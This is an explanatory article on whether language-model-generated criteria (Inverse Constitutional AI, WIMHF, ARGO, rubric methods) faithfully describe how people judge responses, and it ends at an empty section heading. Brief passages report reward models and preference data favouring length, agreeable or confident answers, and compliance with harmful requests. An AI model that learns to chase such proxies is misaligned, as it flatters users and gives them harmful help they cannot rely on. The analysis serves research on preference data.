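# Testing whether model-generated criteria match what people attend to when they judge

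## What model-generated criteria claim about people's judgments

Model-generated criteria are short statements, written by a language model, of the qualities that make people prefer one text to another, such as "answers the question directly" or "uses a friendly tone". Researchers use them to interpret the large collections of human choices that AI developers use to train and rank their models, and developers have begun to score new responses with them. A list of criteria can sound right, and can even predict what people will choose, without describing how anyone judged. Psychologists and economists have spent decades developing methods for testing whether a description of how people judge is accurate.

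### From choices to criteria

The raw material is the preference pair: two responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person chose. Developers gather thousands of pairs and use them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, describe a widely used method, the Bradley–Terry model. It turns the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ of two responses into a probability that a person prefers A:

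$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of 2 gives A about an 88% chance. Training shifts the scores until the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made. The developer then trains a language model to write responses that score well.

A preference pair records a choice but not the reason for it, as Clifford, Amir and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), and a reward model can predict which response a person will pick without showing why. Such data can hide harmful preferences. In *What's in My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues report that on LMArena, where members of the public vote between two models' responses, refusing the user's request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points, with length held constant, and that the votes against refusals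 often favoured toxic content. Once they had described this preference in words, they could find the harmful examples and relabel them, which raised a safety score by 37% without reducing general performance. Written criteria also let users adjust one preference at a time, for example by asking for paragraphs instead of bullet points without changing anything else.

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) also had auditing in mind in *Inverse Constitutional AI*. A developer who cannot describe people's choices has trouble explaining what a model learns from them, or why one model outranks another on a vote-based leaderboard.

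For grading, developers use a rubric, which is a list of criteria, with or without weights, for judging responses. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea to educational measurement. They say the criteria should be explicit, organised, independent of one another and checkable one at a time. A judge model is a language model that applies the criteria to responses and gives a verdict. Rubrics appeal most for tasks with no single correct answer. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes the typical system for these tasks as a generator that proposes criteria and a judge that evaluates responses against them.

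A set of criteria is a decomposition when someone offers it to explain preferences that a person or group already has. The same sentences can also serve as a rubric, so their wording does not show which of the two they are.

### A dripping tap

In an invented example, the prompt is "My kitchen tap drips. How do I fix it?" Response A is brusque. It opens with "Replace the washer" and then gives six numbered steps, starting with shutting off the water under the sink. Response B opens with sympathy about how maddening a drip can be, then explains in one friendly paragraph how to unscrew the handle and swap the washer. It never mentions shutting off the water. A reader called Maria chooses A, as do most other readers. A language model is given both responses and the readers' choices, and it generates the explanation that people chose by accuracy, directness, tone and formatting.

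To get a prediction out of that list, somebody has to combine the four criteria. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) uses a weighted average of yes-or-no verdicts:

$$s(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k a_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response, $a_k$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it does not, and $w_k$ is a weight that the developer sets in advance. Suppose the judge model finds that A meets the criteria for accuracy, directness and formatting, and that B meets only the criterion for a friendly tone. With equal weights, A wins by 3/4 to 1/4. If the weight on tone is raised to four and the others stay at one, B wins by 4/7 to 3/7. So the list of criteria predicts nothing without a rule for combining the verdicts. Clifford and colleagues use the term "executor" for whatever combines them, whether a formula or another language model.

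The $w_k$ are settings and differ from the weight an attribute has for people, which is how much a change in that attribute changes the probability that people choose the response.

### Four meanings of "attend to"

With equal weights the list gets Maria's choice right. Now suppose someone could follow her whole judgment, and it went like this.

Before she reads a word, she sees out of the corner of her eye that A is laid out like a set of instructions, and this decides her choice. She would have picked B if the layouts had been swapped, though she never thinks about the layout. She reads A's steps but skips its opening sentence. Then she looks over B's first line without noticing that it is friendly. She does notice that B leaves out shutting off the water, but she ignores the omission because she would have shut it off anyway. When someone asks why she chose A, she writes that it got straight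 to the point, which is the kind of thing people say about good instructions.

Each of the four criteria on the model's list applies to Maria in a different sense. She looked at the words that carry the tone, and she thought about accuracy. Formatting changed her choice. She gives directness as her reason, but that reason depends on a sentence she skipped. A developer who took the list at face value would work on all four qualities to please her, although only formatting affected her choice.

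Each sense of "attend to" needs its own test. Eye-tracking can show what she looked at. Researchers mark regions of the screen, called areas of interest, and count the eye movements that fall in each. This method would miss the accuracy problem, because researchers can't mark a region around a missing step. A think-aloud protocol, in which people voice their thoughts while they judge, can show what she thought of. Her stated reason is easy to collect because she can write it down.

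To find out what affected her choice, an analyst has to vary the responses. A and B differ in length and in all four qualities, so this pair alone can't show which differences mattered. A conjoint experiment varies the attributes at random over many pairs. The analyst then estimates each attribute's average marginal component effect (AMCE), the average change in the probability that a response is chosen when that attribute changes and the others vary at random.

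The most convenient check is held-out prediction, which tests whether the criteria predict choices the model has not seen. It gives only indirect evidence about any of the four meanings, because a criterion can predict choices when it merely correlates with whatever produces them. For example, a numbered layout could predict choices that are based on length, since numbered answers tend to be longer.

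Maria is made up, but studies of real people have found similar gaps. Balcombe, Fraser and McSorley (2013) tracked people's eyes during choice experiments, in which participants choose between options that differ in several attributes. The attributes people reported attending to differed substantially from the ones they had looked at. Most people looked at most attributes most of the time, and there was no compelling evidence that more valued attributes drew more or less attention. The review *Modeling Eye Movements During Decision Making* describes how people can also fixate on something and still miss it because their attention is elsewhere.

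When people judge AI responses, the features associated with their choices can also differ from those they say matter. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people stated how much seven qualities mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. Length was not one of the seven qualities, but among responses to the same prompt it had the strongest association with ratings of any feature they measured. One standard deviation of extra length went with 5.56 more points on a 100-point scale. People also perceived longer responses as more factual and informative, so someone who rewards length may sincerely report that they care about facts. They may be partly right, since a longer answer has room for more facts. The study is correlational, and it would take an experiment to show that length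 itself affected the ratings.

### Faithful, plausible and rationalized

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation of a model's decision plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning that produced the decision. Both terms were already in use, but Jacovi and Goldberg criticize researchers for conflating them. In their example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case in this situation. They add that asking people to rate explanations measures only plausibility, since the raters cannot see the model's reasoning. They also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation short enough to read will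 leave something out.

All of that also applies to explanations of people's judgments, but these are harder to test. A researcher can rerun a model on edited text as often as necessary, while a person gets tired and remembers the previous version.

In these terms, "directness" is a plausible but unfaithful account of Maria's choice. It is a rationalization, a plausible reason that is given after a choice but did not produce it. She need not be lying, and psychologists have found that people readily explain choices they never made. Language models can write such reasons for any option they are given. The default prompt in *From Weights to Words* (2026) asks a model for short, general preferences that favor each option in a pair, so there are reasons for both options whichever one a person picks. If Maria had chosen B, the reason "prefers a friendly explanation to a list of orders" would already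 have been available.

Wang (2026) argues in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* that a system that predicts choices and then attaches well-written reasons to its predictions will pass tests of predictive accuracy and plausibility, but neither test distinguishes it from a system that has found the real reasons. Wang proposes stating which part of the decision an account is supposed to capture, then looking for evidence that a system that only narrates decisions could not produce. Even if the language model really did use accuracy to predict A, so that the criteria are faithful to its own computation, they might still be wrong about Maria.

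Findeis and colleagues concede that they cannot show that annotators used the principles their method recovers, and that several different lists may fit the same data equally well. They still think an undesirable principle that correlates with the choices is worth worrying about, whether or not anyone followed it. Movva and colleagues similarly say in a footnote that a model can learn a feature even if it did not cause people's choices. That seems right for auditing training data. If the chosen responses are longer, a model can learn to favour length no matter what the choosers were thinking. But when a developer acts on a criterion to please people, for example by making answers more direct, it matters whether directness influenced people's choices.

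### Whose judgment?

"People chose by accuracy" also doesn't specify whose judgment the criteria describe. It could be Maria's alone, but one person's judgment can be hard to describe reliably. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some recorded choices reflect no preference, and that others reflect one that the annotator formed on the spot and might not repeat. Annotators also interpret words differently. For example, one takes "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Even when tastes are stable, there is rarely enough data on any one person. In PRISM, people differed consistently in how much they rewarded length, but Chen and colleagues had a median of six conversations per person, too few to estimate those differences well.

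Most decompositions describe a group's average, which may not match any individual in it. Suppose a numbered layout makes half of all readers 20 percentage points more likely to choose a response and the other half 20 points less likely. The average effect is zero, so "formatting does not matter" is true of the group even though formatting affects every reader's choice. Less extreme disagreement is common. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in one dataset, MultiPref, and 24% in another, HelpSteer2. In the samples they examined, differing views on how long or detailed a response should be contributed to 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones.

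Criteria can also describe a reward model's scoring. This is much easier to test, since a researcher can change only a response's layout and compare the scores. But the result applies only to the reward model. The standard reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained scored one response above the other about as decisively when annotators were split as when they agreed, so criteria that accurately described the scoring would suggest that annotators agreed even when they were split.

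Finally, criteria may set out a standard that people ought to apply. *RubricBench* (2026) takes this view. It treats rubrics written by human annotators as the reference and counts a model-generated criterion as a hallucination if it matches nothing in them. If a model proposed "is longer" and no annotator had written that down, the criterion would count as a hallucination even if it accurately described what people reward.

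### A good standard can be a poor description

The criterion "Tells the reader to shut off the water first" belongs on any rubric for the dripping tap, since it would improve every answer written to satisfy it. But it doesn't describe how Maria judged, because she noticed the missing step and it didn't change her judgment.

A criterion can also describe people's choices accurately but be a poor standard for judging quality. One of the principles that Findeis and colleagues tested told a judge model to select the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". It applied to about 97% of the PRISM pairs they used and matched the human choice in 57.7% of those, which is a small but real tendency in what people chose. The LMArena votes against refusals are a more serious example, because a developer who treated that description as a standard would be training a model to comply with harmful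 requests.

Criteria can predict people's preferences accurately whether they describe how people judge or set a standard for good responses. The system in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* derives its criteria from the instruction alone, so they cannot record how anyone weighed one response against another. Yet, running on models of four billion parameters, it predicted preferences more accurately on average than rubric systems twice that size that compare responses in pairs. Its criteria presumably predict well because people often choose the better answer. In the dripping tap example, they would very likely favour A, as Maria did, but they would misdescribe how she came to choose it.

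## How models turn preferences into criteria

The errors in a model's list of criteria depend on what the model was shown. If it is told that Maria chose response A, it can supply a reason that fits her choice but had nothing to do with it. Many current methods start by telling the model which response won. A model shown only her question about the tap can't fit its reasons to her choice, but it also has no information about Maria.

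### Asking why the winner won

In constitutional AI, a developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model judges responses by it. Findeis and colleagues turned this around. Their method, Inverse Constitutional AI, starts from existing judgments and looks for a constitution that lets a model reconstruct them:

$$\arg\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big)\quad \text{subject to } |c|\le n$$

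Here $p_o$ are the original choices, $p_M(c)$ are the choices that model $M$ makes when it follows constitution $c$, and $n$ is the largest number of principles allowed. Agreement is the percentage of choices that match.

The algorithm has five steps:

1. A model receives one preference pair with the winner marked and proposes principles that would explain the choice. For the dripping tap it might propose "select the response that gives numbered steps" and "select the more direct response".
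2. A second model turns each principle into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A clustering algorithm then groups the near-duplicates.
3. The software keeps one principle from each group, picked at random.
4. A model goes back over the pairs, this time without the winners, and votes for the response that each principle favours, or marks the principle as irrelevant. The software compares the votes with the real choices.
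5. The software drops principles that don't help and, by default, those that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by right votes minus wrong ones and keeps the top $n$.

Step 1 can introduce a rationalization, because the model is told that A won and must give a reason. Steps 4 and 5 remove reasons that don't hold up across many pairs. When Findeis and colleagues left these steps out, performance fell on every dataset, and no other omission reduced it as much. But step 4 uses only votes, and "Select the more direct response" produces a vote for A whether or not Maria read A's opening sentence.

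Findeis and colleagues also tested the method on 30 pairs they built around three arbitrary rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry, so they knew the true reasons for the preferences. The constitutions often came close to these rules. That is encouraging, though real pairs usually differ in more than one way.

In another experiment, Findeis and colleagues took AlpacaEval, a set of human choices between model responses, and swapped the winner and loser in every pair. GPT-4o wrote constitutions for the reversed choices from 65 pairs. When it followed them on 65 new pairs, it reproduced 66% of the reversed choices, while a model told simply to pick the better response reproduced 27%. This counts as a success for the method, which ought to describe whatever preferences the data contain, including ones the model doesn't share. But nobody held the reversed preferences,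 so the constitutions passed a test on unseen pairs without describing any human judgment. The software the researchers released shows a warning against misreading the principles every time it generates a constitution.

In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the same idea to produce training data. They show a model a prompt with its responses in order of preference and ask for criteria that separate the better from the worse. Some of these criteria are hard rules, which restate explicit requirements in the prompt. The others are principles, which describe general qualities such as sound reasoning, and the model has much more room to make these up. The same model then uses the rubric to judge the responses again without seeing the order. Liu and colleagues keep a rubric if these judgments match the original order in at least half of the comparisons, and they train only on the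 comparisons that match.

With only two responses, a rubric has to pick the preferred one just once to pass, and random guessing would do that half the time. A criterion can also pass by merely describing the winner. For example, "Begins by telling the reader to replace the washer" picks out response A whether or not Maria cared about the washer.

It is also unclear whose preferences these rubrics explain. Liu and colleagues describe the labels as human, but models made many of the choices. Two reward models ranked the responses in their science and medical data. For another source, UltraFeedback, they used the responses that GPT-4 had scored highest and lowest. They then train a smaller model on the rubrics to write one from the prompt alone. This model isn't given the winning response when it writes a rubric, but all its training examples came from a model that was given that information.

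### Revising the reason until it fits

In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025), when a rubric fails to pick the known winner, the model revises it and tries again until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) applies this approach to images. A vision-language model, which takes in pictures as well as text, is shown which of two images people preferred and writes five candidate rubrics explaining why. A separate step checks whether each rubric leads to the recorded choice. The system revises rubrics that fail and discards those that never pass. A language model then merges the remaining rubrics into one with headings and sub-points, which is used for every prompt in the task.

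The paper describes the check as a weak safeguard against the model's own biases, and "weak" seems right. Each revision makes the rubric better at recovering an answer the model already had. If a man kept revising his account of a decision until it matched what he had done, few people would trust the last version more than the first.

With one of these rubrics in its prompt, a judge model agreed with human choices between images 1.7 to 6.3 percentage points more often, depending on the model and the benchmark. For text, Xie and colleagues needed only 70 preference pairs to produce about 60 candidate criteria, which they sorted under five headings. To avoid repetition in the final list, they selected criteria by "coding rate", a measure of how varied a set of texts is. A small judge model using the final list scored 80.9% on RewardBench 2, a test of agreement with preferred responses, compared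 with 78.2% for a reward model of the same size trained on 26 million pairs.

Xie and colleagues conclude that preferences compress very well. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* argues for another reading of such results, in which the model had already learned what people tend to like and only lacked a structured way to apply that knowledge. If so, most of the rubric's content was already in the model, and the 70 pairs mainly prompted the model to state it. Such a rubric may be accurate about people in general, but it is poor evidence about these 70 choices.

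The wording of the prompt also affects the criteria a model produces. *MatrixReward* (2026) gives a model four answers ranked by quality and asks for three to five criteria for judging future answers. The model is told to treat the ranking as guidance, not ground truth, which should reduce the pressure to justify every detail of the order. It is also told not to reward verbosity by itself. That instruction is sensible for a grading standard, but where people do reward length, the resulting criteria would misdescribe how they judge, because the model was told to leave out the real reason.

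There is some evidence that outside information changes the reasons a model gives. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had judge models compare two summaries, one by a language model and one by an older extractive system. The judges saw the same texts with no source labels, with correct labels and with the labels swapped. Even when the swap left the verdict unchanged, the explanations shifted towards the false labels. The effect was smaller when the judge had to write down its evidence on each criterion before stating a preference. The experiment doesn't measure what happens in Inverse Constitutional AI, because the labels gave the source of each summary rather than the winner, and the judges were small, older models. Still, telling a model which text won is presumably a stronger hint than telling it the source of each text.

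### Finding the differences before looking at the choices

Movva and colleagues' method, What's In My Human Feedback (WIMHF), first identifies how the responses in a dataset differ. It uses people's choices only in the last step, to find which differences are associated with being chosen. They call the differences "measurable preferences" because a dataset can reveal a preference only for something that varies. If both responses in every pair used numbered steps, people's choices couldn't show whether they liked numbered steps.

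Movva and colleagues first turn each response in a pair into an embedding of 1,536 numbers and subtract one embedding from the other. The result records how the two texts differ, but a person can't read it, so the researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild each difference using only a few features at a time from a short list. It has 32 features per dataset, with about four active on a typical pair. A feature is positive when response A has more of some quality, negative when B has more, and zero when the quality doesn't apply.

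At this point a feature is only a number, so the second step is to label it in words. A language model reads five pairs on which the feature is strongly active and describes what most clearly separates the responses. It does this five times with different examples, producing five candidate labels. To choose among them, Movva and colleagues have another model read 300 held-out pairs and mark which response fits each label better, with +1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for neither. A label's fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's actual values. The researchers keep the label with the highest fidelity and drop the feature if that correlation isn't statistically significant.

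Fidelity measures whether a label's words match the feature, not whether the label reflects anyone's judgment. The threshold is fairly low. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of about 0.2 would pass, although Movva and colleagues report high fidelity for most features.

Only the third step uses people's choices. It is a logistic regression, which estimates how the probability of a yes-or-no outcome changes with some quantity:

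$$\Pr(y=1)=\sigma\big(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell_\Delta\big)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the person chose A, $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$, and $\ell_\Delta$ is the difference in word count. The function $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve from the Bradley–Terry formula, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The number of interest is $\beta_j$. If it is 0.5, an increase of one standard deviation in the feature multiplies the odds of choosing A by $e^{0.5}$, about 1.65, which raises an even chance to 62%. The length term keeps a preference for longer text from being mistaken for a preference for, say, a numbered layout.

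Movva and colleagues warn that these effects are correlations with annotators' choices and may not be causal. The formula estimates the effect of one feature at a time and controls only for length. If numbered answers also tend to be direct, the estimate for each feature will include some of the other's effect. As a partial check, they put the ten strongest features in each of five datasets into a joint regression, and 47 of the 50 remained significant. This check accounts for overlap among the ten features, but not for qualities that none of the features captures.

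A label can correctly describe the responses people reject without giving their reason for rejecting them. In Movva and colleagues' analysis of the Community Alignment dataset, responses that emphasised sustainability won 34 percentage points less often. When they read the examples, they found that sustainability had nothing to do with the prompts, so annotators were apparently rejecting off-topic answers. A dislike of environmentalism would have been surprising, since 75% of these annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The method may be prone to producing labels that miss the reason because its embeddings cover only the responses. Adding the prompt didn't improve prediction, but without it a feature has no direct way to represent "irrelevant to the question".

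WIMHF avoids the main weakness of Inverse Constitutional AI because the model that writes the labels isn't shown which response won, so it can't fit the labels to the outcome. Movva and colleagues, who developed WIMHF, compared the two methods on five datasets, taking ten features per dataset from each method. They found that 43 of WIMHF's 50 features were significantly related to choices, against 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI. The older method missed the LMArena voters' dislike of refusals and their liking for headings and bold type, and it tended to produce general statements, such as that the response answers the question directly with specifics. The comparison isn't independent, but the pattern makes sense, because a model asked why a response won will tend to name a respectable quality rather than say that the response agreed to a harmful request. WIMHF's features also predict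 choices reasonably well and often match the reasons annotators write down, but neither result shows whether people used those features to choose.

### Searching for a rubric that reproduces a reward model

OpenAI's method has a different target. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026), the aim is to find out what a reward model has learned, by finding a rubric that makes a judge model behave like it. The method, called ARGO, looks for the rubric that minimizes

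$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{reward}},\ p_{\text{judge}})\big]$$

For any two responses to a prompt, $p_{\text{reward}}$ is the reward model's probability that the first is better, and $p_{\text{judge}}$ is the judge model's probability when the rubric is in its prompt. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero only when they are the same. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the dataset. The rubric therefore has to lead the judge to match the reward model's confidence as well as its choice of response.

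ARGO searches by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In each round, a model writes candidate rubrics, a judge model applies them to pairs of responses, and ARGO scores each rubric by how closely the judge matched the reward model. ARGO then updates the rubric-writing model and adds lessons from the round to its prompt. The rubric-writing model doesn't need to explain any particular choice, but it can still include a criterion that sounds persuasive and is useless. Because ARGO scores each rubric as a whole, such a criterion can survive alongside useful ones.

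Sodhi and colleagues ran ARGO on two reward models. One came from the preferences of Population A, people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, and the other from those of Population B, experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. One of the top rubrics for A put relevance and concrete output ahead of accuracy, and described usable content as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also favored accepting the user's premise and replying with confidence. The rubric for B rewarded giving exactly what the user had asked for, penalized invented specifics and favored keeping refusals under 60 words. The two populations also saw different prompts and responses, and Sodhi and colleagues say that the rubrics reflect these differences as well as differences between the people.

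A more basic reason for caution is that ARGO's objective includes no human choices. The reward model was trained on people's choices, and the rubric imitates the reward model, so the rubric also reproduces anything the reward model got wrong about people. Those errors include being too decisive when annotators were split, as Zhang and colleagues found.

For Population A, rubrics trained on the reward model's labels reached about 76% accuracy on held-out pairs, while rubrics trained on users' raw choices reached about 64%. This gap doesn't show that the first set is closer to what users cared about. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smooths out noise in human choices and so gives the search a cleaner target. That is plausible, but they don't state which labels they used to score the 64%. If they used the reward model's labels, the rubrics trained on those labels had an advantage.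 If they used the users' own choices, the second set faced a harder test, because people contradict each other and themselves, and even a perfect account of their tastes would get some choices wrong.

A rubric's agreement with a reward model only loosely constrains its agreement with users. Suppose the reward model agreed with users on 75% of pairs (an invented figure) and a rubric agreed with the reward model on 76%. If the two sets of errors were unrelated, the rubric would agree with users on 63% of pairs. That figure would rise to 99% if the rubric differed from the reward model only where the reward model was wrong, and fall to 51%, barely better than guessing, if it differed only where the reward model was right.

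As ARGO's rubrics came to agree better with the reward model, they also became less explicit about how to weigh the criteria. Early rubrics for Population B had percentage weights or rules that capped the score of a response that failed some test. Most of these disappeared later in training, and the rubrics left the judge model to combine the criteria. The later rubrics therefore reveal less about how the criteria trade off.

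None of this is a serious objection to auditing a reward model this way, because the model will shape the product whether or not it is right about people. A developer would want to know that it favours agreeable answers. In another test, ARGO studied a reward model for web pages and found that it gave more weight to layout than to whether the page worked. It preferred one page with broken buttons. The people whose choices trained it had been comparing how pages looked, so the rubric is weak evidence of how much they minded broken buttons.

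### Writing criteria before anyone has chosen

Some methods generate criteria from the prompt without using any preferences, so the model can't rationalize a choice it doesn't know. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, have a model write between 7 and 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, usually with a reference answer to work from. A model trained with these rubrics scored 35.9% on a medical benchmark graded with doctors' rubrics, compared with 32.0% when the rubric writer had no reference answers and 34.8% when people wrote the training rubrics. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, put this method in the same class as OpenRubrics because both produce a separate rubric for each prompt. That grouping makes sense for grading, but it hides the main difference for explaining people's judgments,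 which is that OpenRubrics starts from a ranking of responses and *Rubrics as Rewards* uses no preferences.

A model that writes criteria without seeing any choices lists qualities that good answers usually have. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Support Vector Rubrics* that this is why such criteria often fail to separate two close responses. "Clear" and "complete" may apply to both, while people tend to write down the specific thing that one response has and the other lacks. On RubricBench, a judge model picked the preferred response in 59.0% of pairs using its own criteria and in 83.1% using human-written criteria. Sun and colleagues nearly closed this gap, reaching 82.8%, by using recorded choices. They had a model propose criteria that distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones, then learned which criteria to use for each prompt. RubricBench's pairs were chosen to be hard,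 so the gap between model-written and human-written criteria is probably smaller on ordinary pairs.

*RubricBench* includes an instruction to write code that would "handle all cases", which was impossible. The human criteria required a response to admit this. The model's criteria omitted this requirement and checked for particular software libraries, and a response that people had rejected for pretending to be complete met them. Even the best automatic method covered only 53.8% of the human criteria, and it started from general criteria that people had selected.

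A compromise is to show the model some responses without saying which is better. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares checklists written from the instruction alone with checklists written after a model had read responses of varying quality and listed the ways they could fail. In a manual comparison on 50 instructions, the checklists based on responses came out better 56% of the time and the instruction-only checklists 38%. Reading responses gives the model information about how they differ, but not about which differences matter to people.

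*From Weights to Words* extends this approach and adds people's choices at the end. The software samples pairs of options, some similar and some very different. For each pair, a model writes an equal number of reasons for choosing each option, before there is any choice to explain. Models then condense the pool of reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions, each with a name and a description of its two ends, such as "public" and "private" for moral dilemmas. A judge model compares options on each dimension, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the comparisons into scores. A regression then finds the direction in the embeddings that best matches each dimension's scores. After these steps, the system uses a person's choices to estimate how much each dimension matters to that person.

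Because the model gives equal numbers of reasons for both sides, knowing which side was chosen can't tilt the balance. The risk now lies in the model's judgment of what counts as a reason. The paper treats that judgment as an advantage. A student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably likes small classes, but a purely statistical method might attribute the choice to Brown coming first in the alphabet. Favoring sensible reasons is usually right, but if some readers simply pick whichever response is on the left, the method will attribute their choices to reasons they didn't use.

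In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, the dimensions improved predictions of held-out choices, and participants' corrections could improve the predictions further. The paper reports no such experiment on responses from language models, but it does include dimensions generated for them. These captured only 6% of the variance in how the texts' embeddings differ, compared with roughly 14–17% for dilemmas, films and wines. Most differences between two texts don't matter to anyone, so the 6% figure doesn't mean that the dimensions miss 94% of people's preferences. It does suggest that ten or fifteen named qualities cover less of what varies between two chatbot answers than between two films.

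The table sets the methods side by side.

| Method | What the model is given | What the criteria have to match | Errors it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Constitutional AI, Findeis and colleagues | One pair at a time, with the winner marked | Recorded choices | Reasons written to fit the outcome |
| OpenRubrics, Liu and colleagues | Responses in order of preference; in use, the prompt alone | Rankings, many of them made by models | Criteria that merely describe one winner; models' preferences mistaken for people's |
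| *Auto-Rubric as Reward* | Two images with the winner marked, and several attempts | Recorded choices | Revision until the reason fits; general knowledge mistaken for evidence about these choices |
| WIMHF, Movva and colleagues | Pairs without the choices | Differences between responses, then choices | Wrong labels; credit to a feature that accompanies the real cause |
| ARGO, Sodhi and colleagues | Results of earlier rubrics | A reward model's preferences | The reward model's mistakes read as people's tastes |
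| Rubrics as Rewards, Gunjal and colleagues | The prompt, usually with a reference answer | A standard for good answers | Generic criteria; criteria that no reader applied |
| *From Weights to Words* | Pairs of options, before any choice | Reasons that sound sensible for either side, then choices | Sensible reasons for choices that had odd causes |

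## Testing whether the criteria predict choices and how much they miss

The easiest way to check a list of criteria, whichever method produced it, is to test how well it predicts held-out choices. A list that predicts no better than chance is a poor description of how people judge, however sensible it sounds. But a list can predict well and still misdescribe how people judge, and even good lists predict less accurately than a model trained on the full text.

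### Scoring a list on unseen pairs

The researcher first splits the preference pairs into a training set and a held-out set. Pairs that share a prompt should stay in the same set. Otherwise, a criterion that only fits one prompt, such as "tells the reader to replace the washer", could score well on held-out answers to the same question about a tap. A model writes criteria from the training pairs. A judge model then applies each criterion to the held-out pairs, either voting for a response or marking the criterion as irrelevant, as in Inverse Constitutional AI.

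Clifford and colleagues define a criterion's coverage as the fraction of pairs on which it produces a vote, and its accuracy as the fraction of those votes that match the human choice. In an invented example, the criterion "gives numbered steps" produces a vote on 60 of 200 held-out pairs and matches the human choice on 42, so its coverage is 30% and its accuracy is 70%. If coin tosses decided the other 140 pairs, about 112 of the 200 predictions would be right, or 56%. A vaguer criterion that applied to every pair would do just as well with an accuracy of only 56%.

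The split between training pairs and new pairs matters because a criterion that applies to only a few training pairs can easily get them right by chance. In one of their runs, 30 principles averaged 88% accuracy on the training pairs and 59% on new ones. The median principle had applied to about two of the 520 training pairs.

An executor then combines the votes into one prediction per pair, and the simplest score for the whole list is the percentage of pairs it gets right. If the executor gives a number instead of a verdict, researchers often report the AUC, short for "area under the curve":

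$$\text{AUC} = P(s_1 > s_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_1 = s_0)$$

Here $s_1$ is the executor's score in favour of A on a random pair in which people chose A, and $s_0$ is the same score on a random pair in which they chose B. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. An AUC of 1 means that every pair in which people chose A scores higher than every pair in which they chose B.

Beating chance is weak evidence for the criteria, because a rule that always picks the longer response often does so too. Criteria such as "more detailed" can score well just by tracking length. It is more useful to compare predictions from length alone with predictions from length plus the criteria. If length alone predicts 60% of choices and adding the criteria raises that to 61%, the criteria have improved accuracy by one percentage point, however well they score by themselves.

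A reward model is at the other end of the scale. It reads the full text, so its score is a rough estimate of how well anyone could predict people's choices.

Movva and colleagues compared a logistic regression on WIMHF's features with a reward model across seven datasets, after removing questions that had objectively correct answers. The regression reached an average AUC of 0.672, and the reward model reached 0.766. Since guessing gives 0.5, the features achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's gain over guessing (0.172 out of 0.266). A larger reward model hardly improved on the one they used. The regression used the features' numeric values, not their written labels. A judge model applying the labels would probably do somewhat worse, since each label matches its feature only approximately.

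### What a good score leaves open

A criterion can predict choices only because it is correlated with the real reason for them, and testing on held-out pairs doesn't rule this out. Suppose people choose answers for being direct, and numbered answers tend to be direct in the training pairs. The same will be true in the held-out pairs, so numbering will still predict choices. More data would only measure this misleading association more precisely.

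Quite different lists can also predict about equally well. Clifford and colleagues had two models derive principles from choices in PRISM. DeepSeek v3.1's list correctly predicted 65.7% of the held-out choices and GPT-4o-mini's predicted 66.0%. DeepSeek's first ten principles included showing understanding of the user's concern, focusing on relationships and fully embodying a character. GPT-4o-mini's included giving practical cash-flow advice, inviting further discussion and not mentioning earlier recipe failures. The researchers picked these two runs because their scores were close, so the example doesn't show how often this happens. Still, anyone who accepts one list because it predicts well has the same reason to accept the other.

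A principle about failed recipes seems unlikely to help with more than a handful of conversations. A language model acted as executor in both runs, and its existing tendency to favor some responses over others may account for many of the correct predictions.

A simple control is to run the same judge model without a list. In Findeis and colleagues' experiment with swapped labels, the model without a list reproduced 27% of the reversed AlpacaEval choices, so it must have matched roughly 73% of the real ones. When Clifford and colleagues gave GPT-4o a list of 30 principles, it matched 64% of held-out AlpacaEval choices. Both samples were small and contained different pairs, so the lower figure isn't evidence that the list lowered agreement, but the comparison also gives no sign that the list contributed much to it.

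### The same principles with different executors

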